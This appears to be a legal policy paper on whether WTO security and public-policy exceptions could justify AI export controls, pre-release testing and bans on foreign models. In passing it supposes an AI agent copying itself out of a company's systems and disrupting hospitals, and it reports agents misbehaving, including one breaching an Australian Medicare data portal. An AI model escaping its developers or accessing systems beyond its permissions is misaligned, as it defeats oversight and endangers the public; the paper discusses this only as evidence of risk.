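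The 2022 and 2023 rulings are compatible because a country can act under the security exception without meeting its conditions. The 2022 panels asked whether the tariffs met those conditions and held that they did not. The 2023 panels asked which provision the United States had acted under and treated the same tariffs as security measures.

The steel panel in China's case had already drawn this distinction. China had argued there too that the tariffs were safeguards. Kobayashi (2024), in a commentary published by Japan's trade ministry, explains that the panel asked whether the tariffs fell within the scope of another provision, not whether they complied with it. The United States did not have to show that it had acted only under that provision. The panel therefore held in the same report that the tariffs fell under the security exception and that they did not meet its requirements.

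The rulings are consistent in law, but together they put injured countries in a weak position. If a government presents an industrial tariff as a security measure, its trading partners cannot retaliate quickly, as they could against a safeguard. They must first win a case, and the government can then block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. Most of the 2018 retaliation that Lester and Zhu describe took the quick route, which was unlawful on the reasoning of the 2023 panels. This is a practical argument for the compensation plans, which would let injured countries respond without first proving that the security claim was false.

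### When the clause leaves nothing to review

An investment tribunal considered a stronger clause in June 2024, in *Seda v. Colombia*. American investors were developing a property project near Medellín when Colombian prosecutors began proceedings to seize the land, alleging links to drug trafficking. The investors sued under the US–Colombia trade agreement, which lets investors sue a government directly. Colombia invoked its essential security interests in its defense.

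That agreement has no list of circumstances, but it has the same footnote as the US agreement with South Korea. The footnote settles the matter as soon as a party invokes the clause. The tribunal held that it had to follow the footnote once Colombia invoked the clause, and it dismissed the claims. Under the WTO's wording, Colombia would very likely have lost at the first step, because a criminal investigation into a building site is not an emergency in international relations.

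*Seda* suggests how the March 2026 American proposal would work at the WTO. It is less relevant to agreements such as the USMCA, which drop the list but have no such footnote. For those agreements, a 2008 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, may be a better guide. France had refused to send Djibouti a criminal case file, relying on a treaty that allowed refusal if France considered that compliance would harm its security or other essential interests. The court accepted that France had wide discretion but held that it still had to act in good faith. It found that France's reasons were of a kind the treaty allowed, but that France had breached a separate duty to give Djibouti those reasons.

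If a panel followed that approach under the USMCA, a government would need an honest reason connected to its security, but it would not have to prove an emergency or show that its measure was necessary.

### Who decides each part of the exception

The WTO reports divide the security exception between the state and the panel as follows.

| Element | Who decides | How strictly | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
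| Which listed circumstance applies | The state must name one | Leniently; the Hong Kong panel accepted a late answer | The state's own submissions |
| Whether there is a war or other emergency | The panel | Strictly; the 2022 panels required gravity close to that of war | UN resolutions, sanctions, broken or continuing ties, trade |
| Whether the state acted during the emergency | The panel | As a plain question of fact | Dates of the measure and the emergency |
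| Whether the measure relates to arms or fissionable materials | The panel, on the 2019 reasoning | Probably a close and genuine link; no panel has applied this yet | None so far |
| What the essential security interests are | The state, in good faith | Lightly near a war, more closely further from one | The state's explanation |
| Whether the measure is linked to those interests | The panel | Lightly; the link must not be implausible | The measure's design and timing, and the state's announced policy |
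| Whether the measure is necessary | The state | No review | None |
| What information to withhold | The state | Untested | Possibly an explanation for the refusal |

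## Whether dangerous AI fits the security exception's listed circumstances

Panels have never considered an AI measure under the security exception or applied its clauses on nuclear material and military supply. The main guides to those clauses are therefore their wording and drafting records.

### Fissionable materials

The nuclear clause covers action "relating to fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived", such as uranium, plutonium and the ores they come from. It would be the most convenient clause for AI because a state can use it in peacetime, against a friendly country, and without showing that the buyer is an army.

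Comparing AI chips and model weights to uranium may give a good reason to control them, but it doesn't bring them under the clause, which identifies materials by a physical property, not by how much harm they could do. A panel also can't extend the list by analogy. Peng's *Data Network as Critical Infrastructure*, a book chapter on cybersecurity and trade law, notes that the panel on China's steel complaint treated the list as exhaustive. The panel contrasted it with the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, where the words "inter alia" show that the listed aims are only examples.

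The security exception may apply in one narrow case. If a model gave detailed help with enriching uranium, a rule against offering that help would have a fairly close link to fissionable materials. A ban on exporting the whole model would not, because almost all its other uses have nothing to do with uranium.

### Arms and military supply

The next clause covers trade in "arms, ammunition and implements of war" and trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". Because it also applies in peacetime, Svetlicinii and Su (2024) argue in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* that it is the proper framework for judging peacetime export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

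Svetlicinii and Su read "implements of war" narrowly, as things intended for combat. Software built to guide missiles might qualify, but a general chatbot would not. Kentaro Ikeda, another scholar of the clause, suggested that a chip made to military specifications is an implement of war and that a powerful commercial chip is one of the "other goods". They do not find that distinction in the text, but they agree that the clause covers chips destined for an army.

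The harder question is how far "indirectly" reaches. In 1947 Australia proposed an exception for export restrictions that a government considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". The American delegate objected that a country could restrict almost anything on that ground, and Canada agreed. The negotiators settled on adding "directly or indirectly" to the military-supply clause. An Australian delegate had asked about iron ore that would go first to ordinary smelters and later to a foreign army. The United States answered that the clause covered such a sale if the exporting country was satisfied that the purpose of the sale was to supply a military establishment, "immediately or ultimately".

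On this reading, a government could block the sale of chips to a civilian data centre that trains models for a foreign army, but not merely because the chips would make the other country richer and more inventive, and so stronger in twenty years.

The same reasoning applies to model weights if they count as goods. For online access, the services treaty has a parallel clause on services that provision a military establishment. A government could use this clause to cut off a foreign defence contractor that was using a model to write attack code, but not every customer in the contractor's country.

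### The purpose test and its weakness

From this history Svetlicinii and Su derive what they call a purpose test. A government must show that the goods are traded in order to supply a military, not only that a military could use them. It must also have had reason to believe this when it imposed the restriction, so evidence it finds afterwards doesn't count. They apply the test to export controls in two stages:

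1. When a government puts an item on its control list, it needs evidence that the item has a possible military application.
2. When it refuses a licence, it needs reason to think that the particular shipment is probably meant for a military establishment.

Advanced AI chips would pass the first stage easily. At the second stage, a government could justify refusing to supply them to a university that does weapons research, but would find it harder to justify refusing a chain of hospitals.

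Military use is hard to prove because armies and their suppliers rarely disclose what they buy, and the government imposing the control can withhold its own intelligence. Czechoslovakia ran into this problem in 1949, when it challenged American export licensing under the GATT. The United States said that one buyer had declared an order of ball bearings to be for farm machinery, but American experts had concluded from their size and precision that they were for aircraft. It refused to name the goods it considered most strategic. The other governments rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1.

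Svetlicinii and Su expect that a modern panel might also relax the standard by accepting proof that a product could have a military use. That would leave almost no limit on AI controls, because an army could use nearly any advanced chip or general-purpose model.

Changes in how armies buy equipment make the line harder to draw. Both sides in Ukraine fly civilian drones, and China encourages private firms to supply its armed forces directly. Governments have also extended their control lists for reasons unrelated to armies. EU rules, for example, can restrict items that a foreign government might use for internal repression. Svetlicinii and Su doubt that the military-supply clause covers such controls unless the military itself commits the abuses. They also argue that AI's cybersecurity risks fall outside the clause unless a military is using the system.

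### China's complaint about American chip controls

The dispute most likely to test the clause is China's complaint about the chip controls that the United States introduced in October 2022. China requested consultations that December and has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. The United States agreed to talk but repeated its position that the WTO cannot review national security. According to a letter from USTR, it refused to let Russia join the consultations but accepted Taiwan, which had cited its 26 per cent share of global semiconductor revenue.

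The dispute has never reached a panel, and the two governments have bargained over their controls elsewhere. In November 2025, the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extends its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the legality of the American controls "a surprisingly close call". He thinks it is uncertain whether the controls breach the agreement and whether the defence would succeed.

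Jaffe doubts that China would easily win on equal treatment, even though American rules presume that officials will refuse licences for China and approve them for many other destinations. No panel has applied the equal-treatment rule to security export controls, and governments have coordinated such controls since 1949 on the assumption that they were legitimate. In the Czechoslovak case, the chairman told members to decide the case under the exceptions and leave equal treatment aside.

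The United States could argue that "export licences" in the ban on export restrictions means licences that share out a quota, not licences that screen buyers for security. China could cite a 1999 ruling against India, where a panel held that import licensing at officials' discretion is itself a restriction. Under WTO guidance, members should also report all quantitative restrictions, including those on weapons and nuclear material, and name the provision that justifies them. A later ruling on Chinese raw materials partly helps the United States, because the panel accepted that a licence is not a separate breach if it only carries out a justified restriction. Whether the licensing rules are lawful would then depend on the security exception.

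China also claims that the controls are investment measures that break a separate WTO agreement. Jaffe thinks this claim adds little, since it depends on the ban on export restrictions and the same exceptions apply.

Jaffe's doubts about the breach seem overstated. The ban itself names export licences and contains no exemption for security, and the WTO's guidance assumes that a government needs an exception. The lack of earlier rulings shows mainly that governments have avoided the subject. South Korea, for example, withdrew a similar complaint against Japan in 2023 before a panel ruled.

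It is uncertain whether the defence would succeed. Jaffe expects the United States to show easily that it has an essential security interest and that chip controls plausibly serve it, because officials announcing the controls said they wanted to slow China's military modernisation. He thinks the emergency clause would be the greatest obstacle, given the 2022 rulings, and that the United States should also invoke the military supply clause. The panel in the Hong Kong labelling case noted that the clauses on nuclear material and military supply describe areas of action, so they do not require a situation as grave as war.

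Jaffe uses a test from Ikeda based on how likely an item is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive it is, and whether there is military tension. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. Jaffe concludes that even a ban on ordinary commercial chips would probably satisfy the clause.

Ikeda's test is easier to pass than the purpose test, and the choice between them could decide the case. Under the purpose test, the reported purchases would justify refusing suspected military buyers. They would justify refusing everyone in China only if the United States could show that it cannot tell military buyers from others, or cannot stop others from passing chips to them after delivery. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on evidence about diversion.

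China's best counter-argument is about motive. In its complaint, China quotes the American statute, whose aims include keeping leadership in science and technology, and says the US control list has about 2,800 items while international regimes cover about 1,800. A plan to stay ahead in technology resembles the long-term plans that negotiators kept out of the treaty in 1947. The American case would be stronger for chips sold to weapons laboratories, and weaker the more US officials talk about winning a technology race.

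### War or other emergency

Only the emergency clause could cover AI dangers unconnected with nuclear material or armies, and whether it does depends largely on who causes the harm.

If a rival state's intelligence service used AI to prepare attacks on power grids, the clause would plainly apply during a war. Short of war, it would apply only if relations between the two governments were close to breaking down. In *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Shang and Du read the clause more broadly, based on the 2019 ruling on Russia. They thought it would cover restrictions on another country's abusive AI if the situation was serious enough, and gave the tension over Hong Kong as a likely example. The panel in the labelling case later found that the Hong Kong situation was not an emergency, so the example no longer supports their reading, though a future panel could still adopt it.

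Timing is also a problem, because chip controls are most useful years before any emergency, when the rival has not yet trained its models. The military-supply clause partly solves this, because a government can use it in peacetime if the chips are going to an army.

A criminal's use of AI fits the listed circumstances less well. The nearest precedent is the debate about cybersecurity restrictions, such as bans on Huawei equipment. Peng (2023), in *Digital Economy and National Security*, identifies two obstacles. Cyber risks are routine and ubiquitous, so it is hard to show that they are comparable in gravity to a war. They also last indefinitely, while the clause is about action taken during an emergency.

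Both points apply to criminals who use AI to write malware. A government may face thousands of small attacks a year, none resembling a war, and the danger may have no end date. A terrorist's engineered pathogen is different, because a single release could kill more people than many wars do. The government could then easily show gravity, but only after the release.

Whether an attack led to an emergency would depend on the definition. The 2019 definition includes general instability, so it might cover a country where public order had collapsed in an epidemic. Under the Hong Kong panel's definition, a terrorist attack could lead to an emergency if the victim's government blamed another state and cut all ties with it, roughly as Saudi Arabia did with Qatar. An attack probably would not lead to one if the terrorists had no foreign sponsor and other governments sent help.

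A government worried about terrorists might do better with the separate clause on obligations under the United Nations Charter than with the emergency clause. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires states to maintain export controls that help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Svetlicinii and Su mention scholars who thought Japan could have defended its controls on exports to South Korea in this way. The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology on a state's own control list that could be used to make such weapons, so a government might list the weights of a model that is good at designing pathogens. A panel could object that the government had created its own defence by choosing what to list, and no panel has ever applied the clause.

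Loss of control with no hostile state involved is the hardest case to fit within the exception. Suppose an AI agent copies itself out of a company's computers and disrupts hospitals in several countries. Governments share information, the company's home state cooperates, and a neighbouring country bans the model. If the disruption is bad enough, that country could argue that there is general instability around it. It would probably lose under the Hong Kong panel's definition, because the governments' cooperation against the runaway system would count as evidence that there was no emergency.

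Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been copied, so a government might want to keep its ban for decades. Panels have not decided whether an exception for emergencies could support a ban that long. *If I Were an Appellate Body* criticises the Hong Kong panel for ignoring how a situation develops over time, and points out that the panel left open how long a breakdown in relations can last.

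### What the list means for each measure

The military-supply and emergency clauses treat the four example measures very differently.

| Measure | Military supply | War or other emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Export control on chips, weights or access | Fits sales to armies and their suppliers; uncertain for a whole country | Fits only during a war or near-breakdown in relations |
| Compulsory testing before sale | Poor fit, since most models go to civilian customers | Poor fit, since a permanent rule for all suppliers has little to do with one emergency |
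| Ban on a foreign model | Poor fit unless the customers are military | Possible if the emergency involves a state that could exploit the model |
| Trade limits on countries outside a safety agreement | Fits only outsiders whose armies would receive the goods | Refusing to sign an agreement is not an emergency |

Under the WTO texts, the security framing is therefore strongest when the threat is a rival's army. It may be weakest for the dangers that AI safety researchers stress, such as terrorists using a model to make a pathogen, or an AI system escaping its developers' control. A government that calls such a danger a security threat gains the right to judge what is necessary, but that right may never matter, because the danger may not fit any of the exception's listed circumstances.

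Regional clauses without a list, such as those in the USMCA and the CPTPP, avoid this problem, but newer rules do not always follow them. Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, criticised the draft e-commerce agreement negotiated by a group of WTO members for adopting the GATT and GATS security exceptions unchanged. It pointed out that these exceptions do not cover AI that runs or compromises critical infrastructure in peacetime.

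Peng thinks the old list is too narrow but that clauses with no list may be too easy to abuse, particularly when a government's security concerns are mixed with commercial ones. She suggests that governments agree on a definition of critical infrastructure and use it to judge which security claims are plausible. The definition would help in judging claims about a model that can shut down a water system, whether a criminal directs it or it acts on its own. It would help little with claims about a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the target is people, not infrastructure.

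## Whether AI safety measures can pass the necessity test

Many of the dangers that AI safety researchers stress fit the security exception's list badly, so a government will often have to defend its measure under the public-policy exceptions. Panels and the Appellate Body have applied these exceptions dozens of times since 1995. They normally take four questions in order:

1. Did the government design the measure to serve one of the listed aims, such as health or public order?
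2. Does the measure contribute enough to that aim, given how important the aim is and how much trade the measure restricts?
3. Could the government reasonably have used another measure that protects as well and restricts trade less?
4. Does the government apply the measure without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, and without using it as disguised protection? This is the opening condition.

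The defending government has to prove every part of its defence, except that the complaining government has to propose any alternative measure. The defence fails if it falls short on any one point.

The Appellate Body has changed its account of how much a measure must contribute to its goal. In a 2000 ruling on South Korean beef sales, it placed "necessary" much closer to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution to". In 2007, in a case about Brazil's import ban on retreaded tyres, it asked only for a material contribution, one that is more than marginal. Although the later standard sounds easier to meet, *WTO General Exceptions*, Rangel's study for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that 40 per cent of defences passed the necessity test before the tyre ruling and 35 per cent after it. In every failure since that ruling, the judges doubted how much the measure achieved.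 A government defending an AI rule should therefore expect to spend much of its effort showing that the rule works.

### Asbestos and online gambling

France's ban on asbestos is the clearest example of a defence that met every condition. Canada, which exported asbestos, argued that France had not quantified the risk and that rules on safe handling ("controlled use") would have been enough. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both arguments. A government may describe a risk in qualitative terms, and all four scientific experts agreed that the fibres were dangerous. Nobody had identified a safe level of exposure for the cancers they cause. The evidence also suggested that the effectiveness of controlled use was especially doubtful in the building industry and among people doing their own repairs, who were the main users of asbestos cement.

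The point about home repairs carries over to AI fairly well. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can filter the answers and watch for misuse, much as a factory can enforce safe handling. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the filter at home without anyone knowing.

The United States came close to winning the gambling case that Antigua brought. The Appellate Body accepted that three federal laws against remote betting protected public morals and public order, since organised crime is drawn to such betting. It also accepted that the laws were necessary, reversing the panel, which had ruled otherwise because the United States had not consulted Antigua first. Our World Is Not for Sale, a network that campaigns against WTO rules, stressed that the United States succeeded on this point because Antigua had failed to propose a reasonable alternative. A better-prepared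 opponent might have found one.

The defence then failed on the opening condition because the United States could not show that its prohibitions applied to foreign and domestic firms alike, according to the WTO's published findings. Another American law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States kept the ban and moved to withdraw its commitment on gambling services, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year.

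Brazil's tyre ban passed the necessity test but failed on the same condition. Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc because a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against the ban. The Appellate Body held that this reason was unrelated to health. A government that banned dangerous foreign models but exempted those from its trade partners would face the same problem, even if a treaty required the exemption.

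### Palm oil

The EU sets targets for renewable energy in transport, and biofuels count towards them. Growing crops for fuel can push food farming into forests, an effect known as indirect land-use change. The EU classed palm oil as a high-risk crop, capped how much of it could count and decided to phase it out. Malaysia and Indonesia filed separate complaints, which the same panel heard.

The panel accepted the EU's climate aim and its right to pursue it with limits of this kind, but found fault with how the EU administered them. The EU had not reviewed the data behind its risk classification in time, as Argus Media reported, and the way it drew up the criteria for certifying low-risk fuel failed to prevent arbitrary discrimination between countries. The Jakarta Post's *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025) also mentions deficiencies in how the EU prepared and published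 its measures.

Both sides claimed to have won. The European Commission's *WTO rules on renewable energy dispute* (2024) presented the Malaysian ruling as upholding the EU's ability to act on climate. The New Straits Times listed the findings in Malaysia's favour, including that the limits treated palm-based fuel less favourably. One panelist went much further in a separate opinion at the end of the 2024 report published by the WTO, calling the measure a disguised restriction on trade. Members adopted the Malaysian report on 26 April 2024, according to the WTO's *European Union and certain Member States*, and the Indonesian one in February 2025.

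The EU could fix these faults without giving up its policy, which is encouraging for AI rules, but AI rules could easily repeat them. Measures of AI capability go out of date faster than data on deforestation. A threshold based on the computing power used in training, like the one in the EU AI Act, may soon cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A government would need to review its threshold on a schedule and give foreign developers a workable way to show that their models are safe.

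### Tax credits and public morals

In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled on a US attempt to defend something close to industrial policy on moral grounds. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gives tax credits to clean-energy projects. A project could earn a bonus, worth 10 percentage points for the investment credit, if all its structural steel and iron came from the United States and a minimum share of its components was made there. That share started at 40 per cent and was due to reach 55. China complained in March 2024.

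The United States did not dispute that the bonus broke the rules against favouring local content. It argued only that the bonus protected American public morals from China's conduct. Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* lists four norms it invoked, against unfair competition, forced labour, theft and coercion. USTR's *Closing Statement of the United States* (2025) traces these norms to the Constitution and to laws dating back to 1890. The United States argued that depending less on Chinese suppliers would protect them and that earlier efforts had failed. China replied that economic grievances are not morals, and the EU, as a third party, agreed that purely economic concerns fall outside the exception.

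The panel accepted that forced labour and theft offend American public morals, but it did not accept the norms against coercion and unfair competition. The United States had not explained what its norm against coercion covered, and the conduct it called unfair competition went beyond what American competition law prohibits. China had also submitted evidence that the United States itself pursued dominance in energy, AI and semiconductors through subsidies and executive orders.

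The panel then had to decide how closely to examine the purpose of the bonus. On the lenient view, it was enough that the bonus was "not incapable" of protecting morals. Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, explain that the panel instead assessed the purpose for itself, using the text, the legislative history and the way the bonus worked. The evidence went against the United States:

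- The Act does not mention morals, and ministers and senators had promoted it as a way to strengthen energy security, supply chains and manufacturing.
- A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit, so the law expressed no disapproval of that steel.
- The steel rule also excluded steel from countries such as Japan and Canada, which the United States did not accuse of anything.
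- Even at the strictest level, up to 45 per cent of a project's components could come from China.

The defence therefore failed on the first question, and the panel did not consider necessity or the opening condition. It recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026.

USTR responded that the report underscored its "serious doubts" about the WTO's ability to regulate trade in a world of large imbalances. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the ruling "absurd", according to The Daily Star's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*. The October deadline was not binding because the United States then appealed to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

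The case is weaker evidence about sincere safety measures than its result might suggest. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, who thought the exceptions for health or natural resources would have been more plausible. Tucker suspected that the Trump administration preferred losing to defending President Biden's climate policy.

The same dispute could have produced a direct comparison of the two framings. The Act also barred companies that the United States called "foreign entities of concern" from the supply chains of subsidised electric vehicles. In its pleadings, USTR (2025) described that rule as "expressly a matter of U.S. national security" and invoked the security exception. Congress ended the vehicle credit in 2025, China dropped the claim that October, and the panel did not rule on it.

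Galbraith and Wu expect that the ruling may push governments towards the security exception, where review is lighter. That is reasonable for industrial policy, because the public-policy exceptions now offer it very little. A government with test results showing that a model is dangerous is better placed to use them, provided it recorded that reason when it acted. Naidu advises governments to state the aim they will later plead in the legislative record from the start. The United States would still have a problem, because anyone challenging an American ban on a foreign model could cite the same orders on AI dominance that China cited in this case.

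### Two successes in 48 attempts

Public Citizen campaigns against the reach of trade rules into domestic policy. Its best-known figure on this subject is that governments succeeded with the public-policy exceptions in only two of 48 attempts during the WTO's first 26 years. Rangel breaks it down as follows.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Panel or Appellate Body treated the exception as irrelevant or inadmissible | 8 |
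| Failed because the measure did not serve the aim | 9 |
| Failed because the measure was not "necessary" or not "related to" the aim | 17 |
| Failed on the opening condition | 12 |
| Succeeded | 2 |

An attempt counts as a success only if the exception saved a measure that would otherwise have broken a rule. The count therefore leaves out the asbestos case, because the Appellate Body also held that Canada had not proved a breach. Some disputes appear more than once because Rangel lists them separately for each aim the government pleaded.

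Both successes were American rules, one to protect sea turtles and the other to protect dolphins. They fell under the clause on conserving natural resources, which covers measures "relating to" that aim, an easier standard than "necessary". In each case the United States first lost, then changed its rule and successfully defended the new version. No government has succeeded in Rangel's sense under a clause that uses the word "necessary", and an AI safety measure would usually have to rely on such a clause.

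The record has not improved since. In 2022, panels or arbitrators rejected Türkiye's defence of its rules on medicines and Indonesia's defence of its ban on nickel ore exports. They have also rejected the EU's defence in both palm oil cases and the American defence of the tax credits. By Rangel's method, two of at least 53 attempts have succeeded. The American defence relied on public morals and failed on the question of aim, which no public-morals defence in the original count had done.

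The figure is an accurate count, but it is a poor guide to how any particular measure would fare. Governments mostly bring cases they expect to win, and defendants lose about 91 per cent of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling, according to the same study. Many of the failed measures openly favoured local producers. Defences under the same GATT clause can also succeed outside the WTO. In 2020, arbitrators under the EU's agreement with Ukraine accepted Ukraine's export ban on ten rare types of wood as necessary to protect plant life.

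A more useful figure for AI is that 12 of the 14 defences that reached the opening condition failed there. A government with a good reason to restrict a dangerous model is most likely to go wrong by leaving someone else's equally dangerous model unrestricted.

### Acting on a minority view

Supporters of precaution can cite the asbestos ruling. The Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion" instead of following the scientific majority, and that a panel does not have to decide by the weight of the evidence. On this argument, a government could restrict an AI model because serious researchers consider it dangerous, even if most of their colleagues disagree. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction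 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A panel would find it hard to call them unqualified.

The argument has two limits. The evidence against asbestos was nearly unanimous, so the Appellate Body never had to decide a case on a minority view. Also, the principle helps to establish that a danger exists, but the government must still show that its measure reduces the danger. The 2023 statement is about AI in general, so it gives a panel no information about the particular model a government has banned or what the ban achieves.

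A dispute over corn shows that a precautionary measure can fail under trade law if it lacks a proper risk assessment. In 2023 Mexico banned genetically modified corn in dough and tortillas and told its agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. It argued that Mexicans eat far more corn than other people, mostly as tortillas, so foreign safety approvals did not settle whether the corn was safe for them. The United States challenged the measures under the USMCA, and in December 2024 the panel ruled in its favor on all seven claims. The panel held that Mexico had not based its measures on a proper risk assessment or on international standards, and that the public-policy exceptions did not justify them. It accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a risk assessment. Mexico dropped the restrictions in February 2025.

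The corn ruling does not directly govern AI, because it applied special food-safety rules that require a risk assessment, and the public-policy exceptions do not require one. The two rulings are also compatible, since a minority of scientists can supply a respectable assessment, and Mexico lost because it lacked one. A government worried about AI should therefore test the actual model, for the ways people in its country use it, before a dispute starts.

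Unlike the public-policy exceptions, the WTO's food safety agreement also lets a state restrict a product provisionally when the science is insufficient, as long as the state seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. A government that banned an AI model on early evidence could commit to a similar review by setting a date for a new test. The ban might still fail a legal challenge, but it would look much less like protectionism.

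### What evidence a panel would see in 2026

The evidence differs a great deal between dangers, and so would a government's chances.

For biological weapons, the best experiment so far found no clear effect from AI assistance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 per cent of the people with AI completed the core tasks, against about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled results suggested that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the data were compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the chance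 of success to a more than 2.5-fold increase.

A government whose model has been banned would cite the trial's main result. The government defending the ban would answer that the trial used models from mid-2025 and that much stronger ones are now on sale. It could also cite developers' own judgments, such as Anthropic's September 2026 system card, in which the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. A panel would probably take that judgment seriously because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a danger to a regulator, although the judgment reflects caution as well as measurement.

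The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, because the attacks are already happening. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 notices of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. It also reported that AI may have played a part in many of the breaches. On 5 December the FBI warned, in an alert reported by Newsweek, that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

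These reports would convince a panel that the danger is real, but they would do less to show that a measure is necessary. The British agency also said that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. A complaining government would cite this as proof of a less restrictive alternative. The reports also describe attackers using cheap open models and resold access, which a ban on one commercial service would not affect.

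Evidence of AI systems acting outside human control consists mostly of incidents. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age. A panel could accept such cases as evidence of a risk to public order, but they only weakly support a claim about large-scale loss of control. For that claim, a government would have to rely on the minority-view principle and on forecasts.

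### Compulsory testing before release

Suppose Australia bans the sale of any model above a set level of capability until a state laboratory has tested how much the model helps with making pathogens. A neutral rule like this usually does not breach services commitments. A dispute would arise if the rule put foreign developers at a disadvantage in practice, for example because the laboratory cleared local models in two weeks and foreign ones in six months, or because a foreign developer's home government forbade the developer to hand over the weights.

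Australia would have little trouble showing that its law aims to protect life, since the safety test concerns a direct threat to life and the law would presumably state this. It would also have to show that the test finds dangerous capabilities often enough to make a material contribution to that aim. A laboratory may miss capabilities that users later draw out with cleverer prompts, but a test that catches some dangerous models before release probably meets this standard.

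Most of the argument would be about alternatives, of which the complaining government could propose several.

- **Testing by the developer.** The developer would run the tests itself and publish a report, which is roughly what the EU AI Act requires. Australia could answer that a company with billions of dollars riding on a release is a poor judge of its own model. This answer is stronger if the state laboratory has found problems that developers missed.
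- **Recognising foreign tests.** If a British laboratory has already run equivalent tests, repeating them costs time and adds little protection. Australia could object that the British tests use a lower standard or that Britain will not share the details, but not simply that the laboratory is foreign.
- **Monitoring after release.** A developer could watch for misuse and block offenders. This might be enough for a model that people use online. It does nothing for weights that users have downloaded.

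Recognising foreign tests seems to be the alternative most likely to defeat Australia's necessity defence, and also the easiest to build into the rule. In the turtle case, the United States first lost because it required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme and had not negotiated seriously with all of them. It succeeded after it changed its policy and negotiated in good faith, and the Appellate Body did not require it to reach an agreement first. Australia could likewise accept tests from any laboratory that meets a published standard, whatever country it is in.

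To satisfy the opening condition, Australia would have to test its own developers' models to the same standard and at the same speed. It would also have to keep the capability threshold up to date, as the palm oil reports suggest.

If the model counts as a good, the necessity standard in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also applies, and it covers both security and health aims. A panel must consider the available scientific and technical information and the risks of failing to achieve the aim, which helps a government defend its measure when the possible harm is very large. A government may also skip the usual advance notice and comment period when an urgent problem of safety or national security arises.

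### Banning a foreign model

Suppose the Australian laboratory finds that a foreign model reliably helps novices grow a dangerous virus, and the government bans the model. If Australia has opened the relevant services sector, the ban must be justified under an exception.

The strength of Australia's case depends first on how people obtain the model. If the developer runs it on its own computers, blocking the service keeps most Australians from using it, so Australia can easily show that the ban contributes to its aim. If the weights are free to download, a ban stops law-abiding companies from offering the model, but a terrorist can still get a copy from abroad. A panel might call that contribution marginal. Australia could reply that having fewer hosts and copies still makes the model harder to find and use, but it would need evidence for this.

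If the developer runs the model itself, the complaining government can propose alternatives to a ban, such as filters on dangerous answers, identity checks for users or a version without the dangerous knowledge. Under the asbestos ruling, Australia could reject a filter that does not work, and its laboratory could show this by getting round the filter. If the weights are downloadable, users can remove the filter themselves, so a ban is easier to justify as the only adequate measure, although it is also harder to enforce.

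If Australia banned a model because it is good at hacking, the complaining government would probably suggest better security for the computers under attack instead. Brazil faced a similar argument in the tyre case, when the EU proposed better ways of collecting and disposing of old tyres. The Appellate Body held that measures already in a government's wider policy do not count as substitutes for another part of it. Australia could therefore keep the ban, as long as it is actually improving the security of its systems too.

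If Australia relies on a zero-risk standard to reject milder alternatives, it has to apply the same standard to every Australian model and to models from its allies. A government that tolerates a small risk from a local company will find it very hard to explain why it tolerates none from a foreign one. The United States lost *US–Gambling* because it could not show that its ban on remote betting applied to domestic as well as foreign horse-racing services.

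A ban based on a model's capabilities is much safer legally than one that names a country. Australia would do best to publish the capability threshold before it bans anything, test all comparable models, give the developer a chance to fix the problem, and lift the ban if a later version passes. An emergency ban could come before some of these steps, but the government should then complete them quickly.

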